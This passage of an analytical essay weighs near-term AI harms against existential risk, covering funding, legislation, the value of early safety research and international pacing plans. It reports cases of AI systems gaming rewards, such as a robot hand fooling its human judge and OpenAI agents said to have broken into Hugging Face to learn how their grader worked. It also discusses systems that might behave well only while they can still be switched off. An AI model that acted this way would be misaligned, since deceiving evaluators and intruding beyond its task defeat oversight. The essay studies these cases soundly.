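Warnings of extinction may hold too little public attention to draw much of it away from near-term harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced sustained public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths and find it hard to picture exponential growth. Public concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. The paper also reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, according to the Centre for Future Generations'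 *AI Risk Communication for Public Mobilization*. If this is right, people who fear superintelligence have a practical reason to talk more about near-term harms, because the public is more likely to listen.

### News coverage and searches

Erich Grunewald made the earliest systematic attempt to measure distraction outside a laboratory, in 2023 work that Swoboda and colleagues cite. He compared Google searches before and after that spring, when the letter asking for a pause and the statement on extinction made headlines. Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose, as did searches for several organisations that work on present harms. Critics of the extinction warnings, including Emily Bender, gained Twitter followers faster than before.

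Grunewald also tried to separate the effect of extinction warnings from the effect of growing interest in AI generally. Most of the effects he estimated were too small to distinguish from zero. Interest in existential risk seemed to reduce searches about copyright and increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's organisation. He had to assume that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which is unlikely, and he regarded the evidence as weak. It is still some evidence that interest in present harms did not suddenly collapse in 2023.

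A later count suggests that existential risk received a small share of news coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used a language model to sort the negative effects of AI that news media reported. It put 1,647 items, or about 3.5%, in the category for human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The category for harmful effects of AI policy and regulation was larger, at 6.1%.

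At that level, extinction can hardly have crowded other harms out of the news as a whole. But such a count gives a front-page interview with Geoffrey Hinton the same weight as a paragraph in a trade magazine, even though the interview is much more likely to influence a minister. The count also predates the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into companies' systems, and the warnings from Anthropic's staff that followed. Ethan Mollick's complaint that doomsday talk is "stealing all the attention" may be truer of autumn 2026 than of two years earlier. Testing it would require a new count that also measured prominence.

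Concern about existential risk could also distract international negotiators from the priorities of poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that the fear of extinction reflects the priorities of wealthy countries, and points to the damage that disinformation had already done in Kenya before language models existed. Surveys of American and British readers can't show whether this distraction happens.

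### Where the money comes from

Funding for work on existential risk is growing fast. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the charitable grants platform Manifund, lists thirteen funders of AI safety, whose figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the total in each year, with $409 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026.

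These totals include money for other purposes. Coefficient's 2025 figure includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and its $1 billion for 2026 is for catastrophic risks of all kinds. The OpenAI Foundation expects to give $250 million, but its programme includes the effects of AI on young people, which is a near-term harm. It had published no list of its grants by November. The totals also count some money twice, because funders give through one another. However, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* leaves out any grants that Coefficient does not make public and nobody has announced elsewhere, and including them would raise the totals.

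A stricter estimate for 2026 would replace Coefficient's $1 billion with the roughly $530 million in grants that Manifund could identify by November, and leave out the OpenAI Foundation. That gives a total of about $1.1 billion, still almost twice the 2025 figure. Shulman and Thornley's estimate that the world spends less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic AI risk is therefore badly out of date. By their estimate, an extra $1 billion would be more than ten times the world's annual spending, but it would now be less than one year's philanthropic funding.

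The most visible fund on the near-term side is much smaller. Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, have promised the Humanity AI programme $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The programme covers democracy, education, the arts, work and security, so it could fund the protection of musicians' copyright as well as investigations of automated lending. Its first grants totalled $18 million and went to work such as public education about AI, policy research and journalism, according to the foundation's *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI*.

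On these figures, existential risk receives eleven to eighteen times as much philanthropic money a year as near-term harms. But the comparison sets a fairly full list of existential-risk donors against a single coalition of foundations working on near-term harms. It leaves out those foundations' other grants and, more importantly, the regulators, courts, fraud investigators and trade unions that already deal with near-term harms. Nobody seems to have calculated the full total, which would depend heavily on whether to count the entire budget of a body such as an employment tribunal as spending on AI.

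Loi, Müller and Spielkamp argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that the "outsized" resources devoted to existential risk are evidence that concern about it redirects money from present harms. They cite $336 million that Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, had directed to AI safety. In job advertisements from OpenAI and Anthropic on a single day in August 2025, they also found fewer research posts on the effects of AI on society than on speculative dangers. These figures show that work on existential risk is better funded, but they could show that it took money from work on present harms only if the same donors would otherwise have paid for work on problems such as biased software or wrongful arrests.

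Coefficient, the biggest donor, seems unlikely to be diverting money from near-term AI harms. It grew out of a partnership with GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save the most lives per dollar, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. If it stopped funding AI safety, much of the money would probably go to global health or other causes it already favours. Concern about existential risk may well be taking money from malaria prevention, which is a serious objection but a different one from the Distraction Argument. Some money is also moving the other way. In October 2026 Coefficient said that by default it would donate its stakes in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation.

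The critics' funders have not cut back either. In November 2023, months after the statement on extinction, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, and Humanity AI promised a larger sum two years later. In 2021 the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it granted the group $1.33 million over three years. Donors might have given more if nobody had warned of extinction, but the publicity those warnings brought to AI could just as well have helped the critics raise money.

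Even if concern about existential risk does not distract from near-term harms, this growth in funding strengthens the case for giving the next dollar to near-term work. If yearly funding for existential risk has risen from $100 million to $1.1 billion, under the logarithmic rule an extra dollar now achieves about an eleventh of what it did, provided the field has not found much better uses for it. A donor who preferred existential risk because hardly anyone was funding it should therefore reconsider. However, a field can have plenty of money and still lack people with the right skills.

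### Which laws passed, and which slipped

Distraction would do the most harm in lawmaking, because a legislature has limited time and a missed chance may not return for years. Sorting some of the main Western measures by the harm they address shows a mixed record.

| Measure | Near-term harms | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Bias, fraud, disinformation, lost jobs | Safety testing of the most capable models |
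| EU AI Act, 2024 | "High-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and policing | Duties for makers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| California, 2024 | Several laws on deepfakes and fake content | Governor vetoed a bill on the largest models |
| US federal law, 2025 | Intimate images published without consent | None |
| California, 2025 | Companion chatbots | Safety plans and incident reports from leading developers |
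| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 2027 | Not its main concern | Safety plans and incident reports from leading developers |

The 2023 executive order came five months after the statement on extinction, when any distraction from present harms should have been greatest, yet much of the order concerned those harms. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". In 2025, California's legislature passed laws on both companion chatbots and the most advanced models in the same session.

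The British government's AI safety summit of November 2023 fits the Distraction Argument better. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that existing international processes and national governments could deal better with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues accept this, and compare the summit to a climate conference that discusses global warming rather than local air pollution. That is reasonable if national governments then deal with those harms. The House of Lords, at least, has warned that exaggerated fears of extinction must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation.

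The most worrying case comes from the EU's AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems protect people against unfair automated decisions about jobs, loans and policing. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The duties for makers of the most capable general-purpose models had already begun to apply in 2025. The amendment therefore delayed protection against some near-term harms by more than a year while rules aimed partly at catastrophe stayed in place, as we would expect if the Distraction Argument were right.

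The reasons for the delay were different, however. The European Commission said the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and it presented the change as part of a wider effort to reduce the regulatory burden on business. A government persuaded that AI might kill everyone would have little reason to relax the rules for companies that use it. The amendment also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, one of the clearest near-term harms.

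Opposition to regulation threatens laws on near-term harms as well as laws on catastrophic risk. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, which had provisions on both bias and dangerous models. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill on the largest models in 2024, he said it could burden the state's AI companies and that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive. Here an appeal to other dangers helped stop a law against catastrophe, which is nearly the reverse of what the Distraction Argument describes.

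Influence can also be less visible. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp point to a fellowship programme funded by Open Philanthropy that placed an adviser, Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's discussions of AI policy. An organisation concerned about existential risk thus gained access to an important legislator, and citizens have good reason to want such arrangements made public. Showing that this distracted from near-term harms would take further evidence, such as a proposal on discrimination or fraud that Heinrich dropped as a result.

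### Whether the warnings suit the companies

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives claim their products may one day end civilisation so that politicians worry less about what the products do now. Kayser-Bril considers this a new strategy and contrasts it with that of tobacco executives, who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Many industries have since copied the tobacco executives' approach.

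His evidence is mainly about timing. In early 2023 the European Union was negotiating the AI Act, and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. Some executives, including Elon Musk, then signed the letter asking for a pause, but none of them paused. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. She later pushed to weaken the AI Act. Official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 had not listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI.

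The sequence is suggestive, and von der Leyen's speech shows how easily a politician can combine an alarming forecast with mild rules. But the European Union adopted the Act after that speech, with the high-risk duties included, and did not postpone them until 2026. The companies also did not invent the warning. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and the Future of Life Institute, which is not an AI company, organised the letter about a pause. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that executives planned the strategy together. He thinks they more likely saw that the story worked and used it.

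Loi, Müller and Spielkamp explain why companies might prefer warning about extinction to accepting rules on near-term harms. If superintelligence stays under control, companies keep their profits, and if it escapes and kills everyone, the profits no longer matter. A company can therefore warn about extinction and fund safety research without risking its present business, whereas a rule against manipulative chatbots would cost it money at once. This reasoning applies well to companies that respond to the danger with research and voluntary promises, but much less well to demands for a pause, a ban or strict liability, any of which could cost a company far more than a rule about chatbots.

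Swoboda and colleagues similarly reply that telling the public a product might kill everyone is a risky way to avoid regulation, because voters and politicians may believe it and act. The companies' behaviour partly supports this. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the Californian bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed. Companies using such risks only as a diversion might have been expected to prefer that bill to rules on present harms. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that the company's staff agreements discouraged them from reporting safety risks to regulators. If the complaint was accurate, OpenAI was limiting discussion of danger.

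Companies may also want regulation that suits them. A leading developer can afford safety tests that would ruin a smaller competitor, and a limit on the pace of development could protect its lead. When Dario Amodei asked companies and governments in September 2026 to pace the most advanced systems, he might have been sincere, self-interested or both. His motives alone can't establish how dangerous the systems are. Price observes that people with something to lose often attack the character of those who raise an alarm, and he thinks decision-makers should ignore such attacks unless they bear on how far the warning can be trusted. An executive's financial interest does bear on that. This concern applies much less to Hinton, who left Google so that he could criticise the industry freely.

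Companies' policy requests are easier to judge than their beliefs. If an executive warns of extinction and proposes voluntary commitments in place of binding rules on discrimination or chatbots, a legislator can take the warning seriously and still reject the proposal.

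## The argument that little can be done about superintelligence now

Extra money and attention for existential risk would achieve nothing if nobody could use them to reduce the danger. Some people think it is too early to do so, because nobody knows what a superintelligence will be like. Others think nobody can control the outcome, because rival companies and countries will build the technology whatever anyone else does.

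### Overpopulation on Mars, and airbags before cars

Andrew Ng made his remark about Mars in a February 2015 interview, when he worked for the Chinese search company Baidu. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* gives his reasoning. Ng said that Mars may one day be crowded and polluted, and people there may be dying, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Translation programs had been trained on far more Chinese and English than any person could read, yet still translated much worse than people. He thought AI that turned against humanity might be hundreds or thousands of years away.

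People sometimes express this view by comparing work on superintelligence now to designing airbags before anyone has invented the car. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, holds a more careful version. Littman (2015) disputed that a machine could rapidly improve itself into a superintelligence. He argued that faster computers cost more and more to build, and that many of the problems involved in intelligence are ones computer scientists think no fast program can solve exactly.

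Two years later Littman explained his position to Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who spent most of July 2017 trying to find out whether superintelligence deserved priority. *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017) reports that he expected people to build AGI eventually but thought it was far off, mainly in the number of new ideas it would take. He had also found neural networks more brittle than he expected, because published results often depended on getting many settings exactly right. He thought people working on superintelligence were making consistent but untested deductions, and that if nobody could tell whether this was progress, it probably wasn't.

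Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. AGI is many conceptual breakthroughs away.
2. Nobody can therefore know what an AGI will look like.
3. Safety research on present systems will not carry over to systems that work very differently.
4. Theoretical research might apply to any system, but without a system to test it on, nobody can tell whether it is right.
5. More work now would therefore do little to make superintelligence safer.

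Someone could accept every step of this argument and still expect superintelligence to kill everyone. Ng also relied on the danger being centuries away, but Littman did not. In an earlier interview, *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, he gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2062.

### Russell's asteroid and Alexander's three problems

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Ng in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In an article adapted from the book, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he imagines that astronomers discover a large asteroid that will hit Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, he argues, because nobody can say in advance how long a solution will take. This reply applies even if the danger is distant, and Russell himself expected superintelligence in about eighty years, later than most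 AI researchers did, according to *Russell’s Human Compatible* on Overcoming Bias.

The asteroid analogy doesn't fully answer Littman's objection, because it shows only that people should start early if they can do something useful. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and engineers know roughly what it would take to deflect it. Littman wrote to Kaufman that this kind of extrapolation succeeds in physics, where people can work out the structure of distant galaxies, but that intelligence is not a physical quantity and nobody understands it well enough to extrapolate in the same way.

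Russell's other comparison is more helpful. He points out that companies are already spending heavily on more capable AI, which he says is more like planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Planners who knew nothing about the rocket would still know that the passengers needed air. Littman's argument fails if AI safety also has problems that people can identify before they know how the AI will be designed.

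Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who often writes about AI, tried to name some in *No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex (2015). One of his readers had compared AI safety in 2015 with computer security in 1945, when Alan Turing might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box. Alexander replied that nobody was proposing to write the code for a future AI's conscience. Researchers could instead study problems that would affect many possible designs:

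- A system that learns from rewards can get more reward by tampering with the reward itself, much as people with electrodes in certain parts of their brains press the button thousands of times an hour.
- A system that maximises expected value might do anything for someone who threatened it with a large enough punishment, however incredible the threat.
- A system might do what its instructions literally say, and cure cancer or end hunger in a way that nobody wanted.

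Alexander gave three reasons not to leave these problems to later researchers with better information. A system might behave well while people could still switch it off and badly once they couldn't, in which case tests on weaker systems would mislead researchers. AI might also go from human level to far beyond it in days or months. Finally, some problems take a long time to solve. Philosophers had puzzled over how to weigh tiny chances of enormous rewards for 345 years without finding a general solution, and the typical AI researcher in one survey expected human-level AI in 25 years.

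He was less certain than the title suggests. He was more than 95% confident in each claim in his case for the danger, but only about 50% confident that useful research was possible and about 50% confident that people should start it at once. If each probability assumes that the earlier claims are true, the whole argument has, by his estimates, roughly a one-in-five chance of being right.

Even a small chance that current work will prove relevant may be enough to justify it. Kaufman suspected that some of the disagreement was about how willing people were to work on things with perhaps a 15% chance of mattering. Suppose a project would do ten times as much good as the alternative if it proved relevant. With a 15% chance of relevance, it would still do 1.5 times as much good on average. Littman therefore has to show that the chance of relevance is very low, not just below half.

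### Whether AGI would come from existing techniques

*Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017) reports what Kaufman heard from researchers. Many general machine learning researchers thought, like Littman, that AGI was too far away for anyone to make progress on its safety. People working towards AGI more often expected it to resemble existing systems, in which case learning to control those systems would help directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and its supporters wanted a mathematical theory of intelligence first, because they did not think anyone could trust a system from observation alone.

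Kaufman concluded that people who thought it was too early to do much about superintelligence differed from those who wanted to make current systems safer mainly in whether they expected AGI to resemble existing systems. This was probably not the only difference. When Kaufman asked Littman to suppose that AGI needed only more engineering, Littman found this so far from his own view that he could hardly say what would follow, but he still doubted that loss of control would be among the most urgent problems.

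The evidence since then has mostly gone against Littman on this point. About four weeks before Kaufman published their conversation, the Google paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. The transformer was a new idea, as Littman had said was necessary, but it is still a neural network, and companies made transformers far more capable largely by making them bigger and training them on more data. Ng's example has held up even less well, since language models now translate well. Littman's first premise is therefore much weaker for AGI than it was in 2017, but it may still be true of superintelligence, as most researchers in the Cybernews survey believed.

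Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more recent version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from their adoption, which they expect to be slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so society would have time to adapt. This is a good reason to expect hospitals and power stations to change slowly, but it is less reassuring about AI companies, which can use a new system in their own research before anyone else has adopted it.

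### Early work that carried over, and work that didn't

By 2026 the claim that early safety research could not help could be checked against research already done. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described how a cleaning robot might go wrong. The robot could knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or switch off its camera if its reward depended on seeing no mess. Amodei and his co-authors also asked how people could supervise a system whose work they had no time to check, how it could explore safely, and how it would cope in places unlike those where it had trained.

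Littman, who had only skimmed the paper, told Kaufman that getting better at specifying what people want was a great research problem. He expected the results to be useful for present systems but not for AGI. Ten years later, gaming a reward is still a problem. According to the safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 did it to find out how the program grading their test worked. Supervising work that people cannot fully check also remains a central problem. One proposed solution, mathematical penalties for side effects, which researchers tested mostly in very simple simulated worlds, has played little part in training language models.

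The clearest success is a method for learning from human preferences. In June 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train programs on tasks that are hard to define in code. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a program's behaviour and asked which was better. A second program learned to give each clip a score that predicted these choices:

> chance that a person prefers A = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

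If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A's score is two points higher, 88%. The original program then practised getting high scores. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

None of these experiments involved a language model, but in 2022 OpenAI used the same approach to make GPT-3 follow instructions. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of an ordinary GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI also used the approach for ChatGPT, released later that year. So a safety method carried over from video games and simulated robots to very different systems, which Littman thought would not happen.

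The method may not carry over to superintelligence, because it only teaches a system to do what people judge to be good. In one of the 2017 experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the person judging the clip into thinking it was grasping the object. A system far more intelligent than people would presumably fool them much more easily.

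MIRI's mathematical programme did less well. In *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, Soares and Fallenstein list topics such as decision theory and logical uncertainty (how confident a system should be in a mathematical claim it has not yet proved). *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017) quotes Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy summarising the case for such work. In his summary, people may be unable to intervene once a system is sufficiently capable, and even a small design mistake could then be catastrophic. If nobody has a satisfactory account of how the system should reason, its designers will probably make many mistakes.

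The programme produced real mathematics. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI found a method of assigning probabilities to unproved claims that no efficient betting strategy could exploit indefinitely. But AI companies did not build their systems on this theory. In 2020 Nate Soares wrote that a newer line of research, which MIRI had begun in 2017, had largely failed. MIRI concluded in 2024 that alignment research, including its own, had gone too slowly, and it turned mainly to policy and public communication. People sometimes find uses for pure mathematics decades later, so the work could still matter, though probably not soon enough for MIRI's purposes.

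Littman was therefore largely right about theory that nobody could test. The outcome also counts against Alexander's view that experiments would need help from "armchair philosophy" because weaker systems would not tamper with their rewards. Weaker systems did tamper with them, and researchers could study the problem years before superintelligence. In 2013 Jacob Steinhardt, who later co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, already doubted that designers needed to build safety in from the ground up. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he suggested that the more technical safety work people do, the later in development they can add safety. That is a reason to do the work early, even without knowing the final design.

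### When safety research speeds AI up

Learning from human preferences also made AI more useful. A language model that follows instructions can attract millions of paying customers, while one that only continues a piece of text is awkward to use. The success of ChatGPT then brought in investment and intensified competition. Kaufman had favoured this kind of research partly because making current systems safer is generally also good machine learning, but that is a drawback for anyone who fears that superintelligence will arrive too soon.

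When safety research speeds up AI development, the harm depends on how much safety work would have been done in the lost time. Suppose a method removes 10% of the risk but brings superintelligence forward by a year. The method was worth having if other researchers would have removed 3% of the risk in that year, but it did more harm than good if they would have removed 15%. Safety work has tended to become more productive as researchers have had better systems to study, so losing a year just before superintelligence could be especially harmful.

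Christiano defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that without it, people would have underestimated what language models could do, and progress would have been slower for a time and then more abrupt. That seems plausible, since companies had strong commercial reasons to find some way of making models follow instructions. But nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and Christiano has an obvious interest in believing that his best-known work did no harm. Research that makes a system's flaws easier to detect without making the system more useful would raise this worry less.

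### No solution after ten years

In September 2026, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger said that no solution for superintelligence is close. He is well placed to know, and his statement could seem to prove Littman right. A decade of research has improved how existing systems behave but has not shown how to control one much more capable than people.

It doesn't follow that the next researcher can do little. Suppose that solving the problem takes somewhere between 1 and 10,000 units of effort, that every tenfold step in this range is equally likely, and that people have spent 100 units without success. The chance that the next doubling of effort solves it is:

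> ln 2 / ln 100 ≈ 15%

Someone who began with an even chance that the problem has no solution should now put the chance of solving it at about 5%. Both figures come from invented assumptions, but a 5% chance of solving a problem this large is far from negligible. Failure so far is better evidence that the problem isn't easy than that it is unsolvable. A partial result, such as a more reliable test for deception, could also lower the risk.

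AI systems may soon do much of this research themselves. Anthropic published a study of such automated alignment researchers in August 2026. If they become good and cheap, a few hours of computing might later accomplish what takes people a year today, which would be a new reason to wait. Littman's worry about testing also applies here. Automated researchers can make fast progress when a computer can score their results, but there is no obvious way to score whether a method will control a superintelligence. They might also be misaligned. People would need reliable ways to check their work before depending on it, which human researchers can develop now.

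### If nobody can stop the race

The other reason for thinking that little can be done is competition. Whoever builds superintelligence first may gain enormous wealth and military power. A company that holds back will lose customers and staff to its rivals, and a country will fall behind other countries. If the most careful developers held back, others would still build superintelligence.

Even if all of that is true, it is an argument against pauses and treaties, not safety research. If superintelligence is inevitable, there is more reason to learn how to make it safe. Someone who combines the race argument with Ng's view, and says that superintelligence is both unstoppable and centuries away, would also need to explain what the race is achieving.

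The effect of holding back depends on how far behind the rivals are and how they make progress. Imagine that American companies are eight months ahead of Chinese ones and stop for a year. If the Chinese companies carry on at the same speed, they take the lead after eight months. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies learn from the output of American models and could steal American algorithms. If the American pause halved their speed, they would need sixteen months to catch up and would still be two months behind when the pause ended. How much a pause would slow them is uncertain, and the effect could shrink as Chinese companies do more original research.

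An agreement between the two countries would avoid the problem if both kept to it. Suppose each government values winning the race at 100, losing it at 20, a joint delay at 70 and extinction at zero, and that racing carries a 10% risk of extinction. A government that secretly breaks the agreement and wins can expect 0.9 × 100 = 90, which is better than 70. If the other side finds out and races too, each has an even chance of winning and can expect only 0.9 × 60 = 54. With a probability *d* of discovery, cheating is worth:

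> 90(1 − *d*) + 54*d* = 90 − 36*d*

Keeping the agreement is better than cheating if the chance of discovery exceeds about 56%. If the governments think the risk of extinction is only 1%, that threshold rises to about 73%. If they think the risk is above 30%, cheating is a mistake even if nobody would notice. These numbers are again invented, but they show that competition makes restraint futile only under certain conditions. Research can change those conditions by changing what governments believe about the risk or by making cheating easier to detect.

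Detection looks feasible for the largest projects. Training the most capable systems takes vast numbers of specialised chips, which governments could track, and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Small projects are easier to hide, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given result. A treaty without inspectors may not be enough. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had none, and the Soviet Union still ran a large secret weapons programme after joining.

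### The proposal to wait until 2040

The most detailed attempt to show that restraint is possible is *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026. In its scenario, called Plan A, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, ten years later than Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) would otherwise expect it in the scenario. Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either extinction or a permanent concentration of power. They present Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast.

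ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* describes the stages of the plan in Japanese. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop developing new models, but people keep using existing ones. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium that manages development. The consortium lets AI become about as capable as the best human experts by 2035, then holds it at that level until 2039 while researchers learn to train honest systems and verify that they are safe. No one builds a superintelligence until after that. The plan includes an estimate that the risk of human extinction from AI is 10% to 30%.

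The plan is also meant to remove the reasons for racing. The AI Futures Project would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. It also proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", an arrangement like nuclear deterrence in which each side could destroy the other's computing power. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained system, so that outsiders could check their work.

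These measures partly conflict. Publishing every advance makes it harder for one company or country to get far ahead in secret, but it also gives anyone who wants to break the agreement the best available methods. The longer the delay lasts, the fewer chips a secret project would need. A plan that has to hold for a decade might therefore be hardest to enforce in its last few years, when breaking it would also be most rewarding.

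The agreement's timing is another weakness. In *AI 2040*, it comes in 2029, a year before superintelligence would be expected without it. Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, in which case the governments would act too late. Lifland and colleagues seem to recognise the problem. *AI 2040* puts the international deal first, but in August they acknowledged that countries might do better to start with domestic rules and extend them abroad later. They described their proposals for domestic rules as tentative.

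Critics have also attacked the scenario's picture of the future. Faster, Please!, an economics newsletter, argues that one "plainly absurd" premise is enough to discredit the whole exercise. Some of the economic forecasts are hard to believe. In the scenario, the American economy is doubling every year or so by 2035, and each citizen receives about $1 million a year from the income of AI and robots. For 340 million people that comes to $340 trillion, about eleven times the country's present output. The two forecasts are consistent, because an economy that doubled every year would grow that much in less than four years, but growth on this scale has no precedent. The plan promises it to make a delay attractive to voters. The reasons for a delay do not depend on it, because people would still want to avoid extinction if AI made the economy grow by only 5% a year.

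Semafor reports that people who favour faster development reject the fear behind the plan altogether. Their position is consistent, since a government that thinks the risk is negligible has no reason to give up the benefits of AI. But their objection concerns the size of the risk, and it does not show that restraint would fail if governments shared the estimate behind the plan.

The political objection is harder to answer. Axios lists as obstacles a gridlocked Congress, an American administration that has only recently taken AI safety seriously, and tensions with China. Kokotajlo conceded that his audience probably won't listen, but thought it was still right to recommend what would be good. Scott Alexander calls the plan a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Opinion inside the industry has moved somewhat. That July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies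 signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to pace development. In September several companies committed to slowing down in some respects, but companies can withdraw these promises, which makes them much weaker than a treaty with inspectors.

Kokotajlo expects an American president to panic about AI at some point, and he hopes people will already be discussing ideas such as Plan A by then, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*. If he is right, preparing a treaty can be worthwhile even while nobody is willing to sign it. Suppose a treaty would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, saving 80 million lives on average. Spending $10 million on inspection methods would then save as many lives as spending it on bed nets if it raised the chance of such a treaty by 1 in 40,000.

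## Acting early or waiting for warning signs

Even if researchers can already do useful work on superintelligence, the same money might achieve more in ten years. Someone who thinks existential risk is the bigger problem could therefore spend this year's money on preventing wrongful arrests or fake sexual images, and save for work on superintelligence until people know what it will look like. That plan works only if AGI doesn't arrive first and people recognise the danger while they can still act on it.

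### Which work to do first

Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), compared planning for a distant danger to being nearsighted. A researcher might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe, then learn that she had chosen the wrong part of the problem or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. Someone who started later would choose better. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 might well have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

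Ord thought other work was worth more the earlier people did it. If a movement is training the wrong kind of specialist, finding out in the first year prevents more wasted training than finding out in the tenth. Recruits can also recruit others, so Ord guessed that an extra hour of early recruitment could produce a hundred hours of later work, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Finally, some research has to happen in sequence because each step depends on the one before. Ord was least sure of this last reason, because the business examples he knew of covered a couple of years at most.

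Ord therefore recommended spending about a decade mainly on setting direction, improving skills and recruiting, and doing more of the research on specific risks afterwards. In the survey he used, the typical expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the typical leading AI researcher by 2050. That decade ended in 2024, so his reasoning now supports direct research much more strongly than it did when he wrote. More recently, in *Broad Timelines*, he has argued that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan a portfolio of work to suit that uncertainty.

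### If AGI might come soon

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) had already argued that this uncertainty is a reason to act early. The paper compares AGI that arrives within 20 years with AGI that arrives in the five decades after that. Only people working now can help if it arrives soon, whereas if it arrives late, many more people will have worked on its safety, and under the logarithmic rule each of them adds less.

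Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI comes soon, after 1,000 researcher-years of safety work, and an 80% chance that it comes late, after 20,000. The relative value of one more researcher-year is:

> aimed at the early case: 0.2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0002
>
> aimed at the late case: 0.8 ÷ 20,000 = 0.00004

Although the early case is only a quarter as likely, an extra researcher-year is worth five times as much there in expectation. On these totals, the early case should get the next researcher-year as long as its probability is above about 5%. At 20%, it should keep getting more until about 5,000 researcher-years have gone into it.

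Cotton-Barratt's own formula also accounts for how relevant today's work is to each case. He asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and their median answers were that early AGI was 0.22 times as likely as late AGI, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and that the late case would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these makes work on the early case about 3.3 times as valuable as work on the late case. The answers varied so much that this ratio ranges from about an eighth, using the lowest ones, to about 150, using the highest.

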